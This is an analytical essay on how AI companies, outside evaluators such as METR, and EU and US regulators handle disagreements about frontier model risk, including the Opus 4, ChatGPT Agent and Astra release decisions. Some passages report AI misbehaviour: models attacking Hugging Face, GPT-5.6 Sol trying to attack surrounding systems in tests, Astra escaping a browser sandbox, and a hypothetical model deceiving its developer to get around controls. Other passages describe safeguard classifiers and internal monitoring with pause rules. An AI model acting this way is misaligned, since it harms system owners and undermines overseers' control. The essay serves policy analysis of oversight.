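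The count's main limitation is that it includes only publicly documented responses. Suppose an evaluator reports that a type of prompt gets past a model's safeguards, and the company blocks it a week later. If the company doesn't announce the fix, or announces it without mentioning the evaluator, the finding is counted as unanswered. Companies sometimes have a good reason not to disclose a fix, because describing it could help attackers get around it. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 unanswered findings, the true response rate would be 57%. Public information doesn't show whether the true rate is closer to 57% or 14%.

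The count probably makes companies look worse in other ways too. An evaluator who reports a flaw privately and sees the company fix it before release may never publish the finding. The newest reports were less than four months old when the study came out, so some companies may still have been working on a fix.

An outside finding can also be wrong. The study's definition counts only mitigations as responses, so it would exclude a company's careful explanation of why a test was faulty. It would also exclude OpenAI's explanation of why it rejected some outside advice on its gpt-oss models, even though that explanation gave readers what they need to judge the disagreement.

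The study's 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often companies failed to act. It is a better measure of whether the public can find out what happened to a finding. The Belfer Center team found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

### Who decides inside the company

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement the work of a developer's internal teams, and the companies' safety frameworks treat them the same way. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee can overrule them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the review to internal councils. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety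 policy make the decision and report to the board.

An outsider may persuade a company's decision-makers but has no vote. Companies' frameworks also tend to use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, so it is hard to show that a company broke a promise by ignoring an outside finding.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to formally include outside review. It committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, having outside experts review it publicly. The reviewers should know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest, and see the report with few or no redactions. Reviewers can therefore disagree publicly, but Anthropic still decides what to do about the model.

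### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator can disagree in public only if its contract with the developer allows it to publish. METR's terms varied a lot during 2026.

For its industry-wide report covering February and March, METR let any company withdraw partway through, for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication.

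The October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment had stricter terms. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften a criticism without being asked.

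On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

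In its November 5 review, METR described a broader right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR began the work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

Even without a veto, a developer may be able to prevent an embarrassing report by ending the arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that an exit clause could make developers more willing to take part, but warns that it would let them suppress adverse findings. The paper recommends a guarantee against this, along with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Detailed reports take more work and could expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets, but they let readers judge whether a developer's proposed remedy addresses the evaluator's concern,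 which readers often can't do from a summary.

These terms cover what the evaluator may write, but it is much less clear what the company should write in response. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### How STREAM treats disagreement

Under the *STREAM* reporting standard, a developer's report on a model should describe any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. Two other criteria help readers judge such disagreements. The report should state what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer committed to this in advance. It should also state how long the assessors had to interpret the results before release, since people who had two days may disagree for different reasons than people who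 had two months.

The standard's invented dispute over a "Medium Risk" rating illustrates what a good report would contain.

A developer can satisfy the criterion by describing a disagreement without resolving it, and could omit an objection by deciding that it wasn't notable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets reporting requirements and does not grade the quality of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. It is also voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability.

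When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Developers could use the same method for disputes over secret evidence. The third party could read both sides' arguments in full and confirm that the public summary describes the disagreement fairly.

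### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. It also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

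The Commission then has several options:

1. It can demand documents and information from the company.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can request measures to reduce the risk.
4. It can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

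Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a non-compliant company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

This procedure could settle a conflict between a developer and an outside evaluator, because the AI Office can run its own test and act on the result. But an alert does not oblige the Commission to open an investigation. The Act lets companies that build products on a model complain about its developer but gives evaluators no equivalent right, so an evaluator with an alarming result would have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to look into it. The developer must answer the Commission's questions, though the public may never see the answers.

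The Act's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. For each of their most capable models, signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They normally have to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, and attach any available reports from the external ones. The external evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

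A signatory must update its report if it has good reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case. An outside finding could trigger this duty, so the code comes closest to requiring a written answer. However, the company is the first to judge whether the finding is serious enough, and it sends the update to the AI Office, not to the evaluator.

The quality of the outside finding also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They warn that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. A developer can then dismiss an adverse result as the product of a rushed test, even if the developer set the time limit.

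### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its own risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by naming an evaluator and describing the work, without discussing any disagreement between the evaluator's findings and its own.

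The law may also have some indirect effect, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. After a credible outside finding, a company might find it harder to repeat an earlier reassurance in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but would have to show that the statement was misleading, not just that another assessor disagreed.

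Members of the public, including evaluators, can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most test results would not qualify. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as an incident, unless it does so in a test designed to elicit deception.

SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on safety an anonymous channel for reporting a serious danger, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An outside evaluator who reports the same danger has no right to updates.

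New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law doesn't require the office to decide between conflicting assessments, though the office might eventually ask companies about them.

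### Washington

The US has no general federal law on how AI companies must treat outside findings. Anthropic has signed what it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge does not itself commit companies to respond to what the auditors or evaluators find.

Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government also has a framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Almost nobody outside the government knows what it contains. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records, which Marcus thought revealed very little. If the framework has a procedure for conflicting assessments, that procedure is not public.

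In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

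Under this bill a judge could in effect choose between two risk assessments, but only in extreme cases. METR's most common criticism of Anthropic has been that a conclusion was probably true but the evidence did not support it. A government lawyer could not use that criticism to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would therefore leave the company's assessment in place in most disputes like those that have occurred so far.

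In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give a company and its outside evaluators time to investigate a disagreement. But the government would still need a rule for deciding when an outsider's evidence justified a block.

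An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do more of the testing itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing advanced systems unless they had taken part. The department's results could also conflict with a developer's, but the department would at least have its own evidence.

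| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone resolve a conflict? | Must the company answer in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No, but the AI Office can investigate and act | Yes, to the Commission, if it asks |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | No | Yes, to the AI Office, if the finding seriously undermines the company's case |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
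| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked, under revision | Only a court, if the government tries to block a model | Not among the reported terms |
| Amodei's November plan | Outline | No, but the government could block risky training | Not among the main measures |

### Auditing claims or publishing evidence

Reformers disagree about what outsiders should mainly do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, starts from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. They point out that consumer products, company accounts and food are all checked more rigorously than AI. They propose that auditors with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

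Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At Level 4, the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

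Grading audits by thoroughness would help readers interpret a conflict, because an audit or red team report that finds no problems should count for more the more thorough it was. But even a thorough auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that it is too early to verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. These claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce new evidence first. They would form hypotheses, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

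Cotra expects three benefits. Competing companies could learn from one another's safety work, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than employees do from rapid progress, could help set standards. Other people could also judge the evaluators, since a published method and its evidence would make it easier to spot those who were incompetent or too friendly to the company.

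The third benefit matters most when two assessments conflict. If an evaluator publishes its evidence as well as its verdict, readers can look for the step where the two sides diverge instead of having to choose whom to trust. They may find that both sides made the same mistake. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator hadn't lied about what it saw, as Cotra accepts.

Full transparency is difficult even for people who want it. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it included an appendix on its methods, but Cotra notes that it did not publish its prompts or code. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment left a much larger gap.

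Audits and evidence suit different claims. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, gave evaluators the model it later released, or switched on a safeguard, because these are questions of fact with clear answers. Cotra's argument is much stronger for a claim such as "this model is unlikely to seek power", which two competent auditors could examine for months without agreeing on what would refute it. The dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research supports Cotra's point, because the parties had not agreed what the threshold meant.

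### Secrecy and security

Companies object that publishing evidence may reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse a model. Anthropic gives both reasons for showing sensitive material to evaluators and having them publish reasoned conclusions. The objection is reasonable for a training method or instructions for a dangerous experiment. It is weaker for a summary of a disagreement, which can often leave out the sensitive details. For example, a company could report that one side counted only the best-known attacks without describing those attacks.

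*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving each party a different level of access to the findings. The company and a body that oversees the evaluators would receive everything, including the confidential parts. A business that uses the model would see what affects its own product. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The important change from current practice is that the oversight body, and not just the company and its evaluator, would have the whole record and could hold the company to any corrective action.

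Giving evaluators more access also creates more places where an attacker could steal information. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, METR noticed attackers probing its systems, and one of them tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be a more attractive target.

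The security risks of outside access are a reason to control how evaluators see the evidence, for example by having them work on the company's own machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on the problem and produced a matrix that lists the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them. Such a matrix makes it easier to challenge a company that refuses a request on security grounds, because the company would have to name the particular risk and explain why none of the usual precautions was enough.

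### Are the evaluators independent?

Critics also doubt that evaluators can freely contradict the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is socially too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the job.

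Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The most important difference is that a bank has a legal duty to deal with a supervisor's formal criticism, whereas Anthropic can read METR's criticism and carry on. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, so its social ties have not kept it silent. They might still affect which questions it pursues or how severely it words an objection, and a reader of the published reviews couldn't detect that.

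Money creates a similar problem. METR is funded by donations but accepts model access and free usage from companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, takes payment from the company it will assess. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. An evaluator paid from a pooled fund could publish a finding that a company disliked without risking the loss of a fee from that company.

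The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a set of independence rules called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps. The check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators also know that they might lose access next time if they write a harsh report, and the rules can't prevent this.

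Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An association could require evaluators to disclose job offers and bar anyone who had worked for the developer in the past two years, though in such a small field the ban would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Evaluators' dependence on future access is harder to address, because disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a company that chooses its own evaluators.

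The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more basic criticism, that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anyone acts, a company benefits whenever the evidence is unclear. The criticism fits Anthropic's draft bill fairly well, since the government would have to prove its case in court. It does not apply to a rule under which the company must first justify a release and then answer its critics, as the EU code partly requires. Outside evaluation can support either arrangement, so its effect depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

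The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up. A legal right of access would do most to protect an evaluator who expects to need the company's cooperation again, because the company could no longer punish a critical report by refusing access next time. A duty to respond would be easier to introduce. A regulator could give a company 30 days to state which parts of a finding it accepts, what it will change, and what evidence would persuade it to accept the rest.

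## What should be decided while the assessments still conflict?

A developer often has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows which assessment is right, and usually no regulator will decide for it. It should first check whether its decision depends on which one is right. If both assessments support release, or both support delay, it can decide now and resolve the dispute later.

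### When a disagreement matters

Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 unit and gives the developer time to remove the danger. An immediate release causes a loss of 100 units if the model does harm and no loss if it doesn't. Delay then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. The developer puts that chance at 0.1% and an outside evaluator puts it at 5%, so the decision depends on whose estimate is used.

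If the two are equally credible, the chance of harm is 2.55%. The average loss is then 2.55 units from releasing the model and 1 unit from delaying, so the developer should delay. A test might be able to show whose figure is right before the decision. There is a 50% chance that the developer's figure is right, in which case the developer would release the model at an average loss of 0.1 units. Otherwise the evaluator's figure is right, and the developer would delay at a loss of 1 unit. The test would reduce the average loss from 1 unit to 0.55, so it is worth up to 0.45 units.

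The answer changes with the credibility of the two sides.

| Chance that the evaluator is right | Average cost of releasing | Cheaper choice | Most that a decisive test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | Release | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.59 | Release | 0.40 |
| 18% | 0.98 | Release, barely | 0.72 |
| 50% | 2.55 | Delay | 0.45 |
| 90% | 4.51 | Delay | 0.09 |

A test is most useful when the options seem about equally good. Someone who is 90% sure that the evaluator is right should delay without putting much effort into testing whether the evaluator is right.

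The size of the harm also matters. Both assessments would support a release if the harm were below 20 units and a delay if it were above 1,000. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm. If the damage were $200 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million at a 0.1% chance and $10 billion at a 5% chance. The two sides would need to settle their disagreement only if the delay cost between those two amounts.

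Real tests are rarely decisive. In the example with equal credibility, a test that identified the right side 80% of the time would be worthless. Even if it supported the developer, there would be a 20% chance that the evaluator was right, and the expected loss from a release would still be slightly higher than from a delay. A test that was right 90% of the time would be worth about 0.2 units. The parties should do this calculation before they pay for a test.

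### Who has to prove what?

When the parties can't agree on how credible each side is, they need a default rule. The simplest is to act on the most alarming assessment, which prevents a developer from overriding an alarming result by finding a reassuring one. But a false alarm becomes more likely as more people assess the model. If each assessor independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five assessors and 64% with twenty. The rule also gives a careless or hostile assessor a veto, unless someone else has to reproduce the alarming result before it counts.

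Another rule requires the developer to show that the model is safe. This is reasonable because the developer has the best access to the evidence and profits from the release. In other industries, companies often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI, because they are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and they can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of.

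The standard of proof can also be so high that the delay never ends. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For a limit of once in a million, it needs about 3 million. Even a delay that ends can cause a larger loss than an immediate release. If each month of delay causes a loss of 1 unit and the work takes three months instead of one, the total loss is 3 units, compared with an average of 2.55 units for an immediate release.

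A developer that has to show that its system is safe may also shop for a favourable evaluator. If each evaluator independently has a one in five chance of missing a serious danger, a developer that quietly hires five has a 67% chance of getting at least one report that misses it. Registering every evaluation in advance would expose this, and letting someone else choose the evaluators would also help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve external reviewers and to request reviews itself.

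The opposite rule requires critics to show that the model is dangerous. It protects useful products from speculative objections, and some delays do harm, such as keeping a good tool from people who defend computer networks. But critics usually have less access than the developer, and gathering proof takes time. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Slower studies finish after more powerful models have appeared. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

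Acting on a pooled estimate avoids giving either side a veto, but the result depends on the formula. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which favours a delay, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.7%, which favours a release. Pooling also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

When the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and precautions are cheap, the developer should usually bear the burden of proof. The case for this gets weaker as precautions become more expensive.

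Developers can also release a model with extra safeguards. Suppose these add a loss of 0.2 units and prevent 90% of the harm. If the two assessments are equally credible, the average loss is about 0.46 units, which is lower than for either a delay or an unprotected release. Finding out which assessment is right would then reduce the average loss by less than 0.06 units. But the parties may argue about the safeguards instead. If these prevented less than about 69% of the harm, a delay would again have the lower average loss.

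### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to release models with safeguards in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for needing them was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

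According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tasks, and some outside red teams said it performed differently from anything they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though these results didn't prove that it had. Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger protections for any model it had not found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so the burden of proof was on the developer.

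Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became essential. The protections included classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found general ways round the classifiers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems to make the model harder to steal. It accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate questions, and let vetted users apply for exemptions. It said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

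In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology. That meant it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this, and outside experts had reported mixed results:

- SecureBio gave the model ten hard questions that required a search of the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3.
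- Experts from Signature Science found that it gave no significant help with designing new biological threats, beyond what existing resources offered.
- Seven other specialists thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a company that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a reason to act. For example, five successive improvements of 15% double an ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

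### How critics judged the decisions

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

Some critics thought the precaution came too late. *ChatGPT Agent*, an article on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why o3 was below the threshold, even though it had outperformed most expert virologists in their own specialities. It also noted that OpenAI's case for safety now depended on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, the model's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one set and 97% in another, but sophisticated attackers might well do better than the testers.

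Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning promises. In the month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic had also changed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. A reader of the article's forum version asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its original commitment, since it had never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This is a weakness of provisional decisions. If other duties begin only when a company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the company might avoid them by treating the model "as if" it had. The company should therefore state which duties its provisional decision triggers.

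People who thought the precautions excessive later got some support from the laboratory trial in which language models did not significantly help novices. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the result. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

But the group with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells about six days sooner. More of them might have finished with more time. The trial also didn't test how much the models would help trained biologists. The result weakens the case that Opus 4 needed the protections but doesn't refute it.

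Anthropic also couldn't have waited for the result, which came out nine months after the launch, when the company had already released Opus 4.6. A precaution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been the right decision. If the chance of harm is 2.55%, about 97 of every 100 delays will prevent nothing, but delaying can still have the lower expected loss.

### When companies change the rules

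In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the ASL-3 protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but that its uncertainty had left it with a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act. It also thought that, without outside help, it might be unable to provide the protections much more capable models would need. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

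Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had included a commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments were worthless. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and it explained the change openly. Still, a default rule offers little protection if a company can rewrite it when complying becomes difficult.

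Competition also makes precautions harder to maintain. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered their competitors' models when assessing added risk. A company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. But it could easily overestimate the rival's model or overlook some of the rival's safeguards. For example, a competitor might overestimate Opus 4 by taking Anthropic's precaution as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework at least requires the company to announce any such reduction and to stay more protective than the rival.

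### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI resolved a later case much faster. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

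Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws, and while solving it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further work with experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer.

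A working attack on a test computer is direct evidence, and other experts can check it quickly. Biology has no equally safe and quick demonstration, which helps explain why the uncertainty about Opus 4 lasted so much longer.

The precautions delayed training and raised computing costs. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

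### What to do in the meantime

A developer can limit a release to a few users while the dispute continues. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and to more network defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it also had a commercial reason to widen access.

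Anthropic similarly offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The company planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model before making models like Mythos widely available. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison called the extra time for trusted security teams a reasonable trade-off.

A limited release can show whether safeguards interfere with ordinary work. It provides weaker evidence about attackers, because trusted partners have little reason to behave like them. It also works only while the developer controls access, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. It does not address risks from the developer's own use of the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

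Extra monitoring can also cover internal use. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and the deadline prevents a long argument while the model is running.

Monitoring is also useful when nobody knows which test to believe. In OpenAI's simulated hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. In UK AISI's later experiment with malicious code, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests measured different behaviour, so both results could be correct. Until someone explains why the results differ, it makes sense to monitor both models closely.

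Temporary measures also need a fixed date for reassessment. Anthropic said what finding would let it relax the protections on Opus 4 but set no deadline for reaching a conclusion. Without a deadline, a precaution can become permanent because nobody has a reason to finish the investigation. A developer could set the date for shortly before its next major release, when it will have to make a similar decision.

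Before the investigation starts, the parties should agree on a test and on what will happen after each result. For example, they could give an outside team 30 days and full access to look for a general way round a model's safeguards. If the team finds one, the release stays limited until the developer fixes it and the team tests the model again. If the team finds nothing after an agreed amount of work, the developer can widen the release. The limits stay if the developer withholds promised access, but they end if the team misses its deadline for other reasons.
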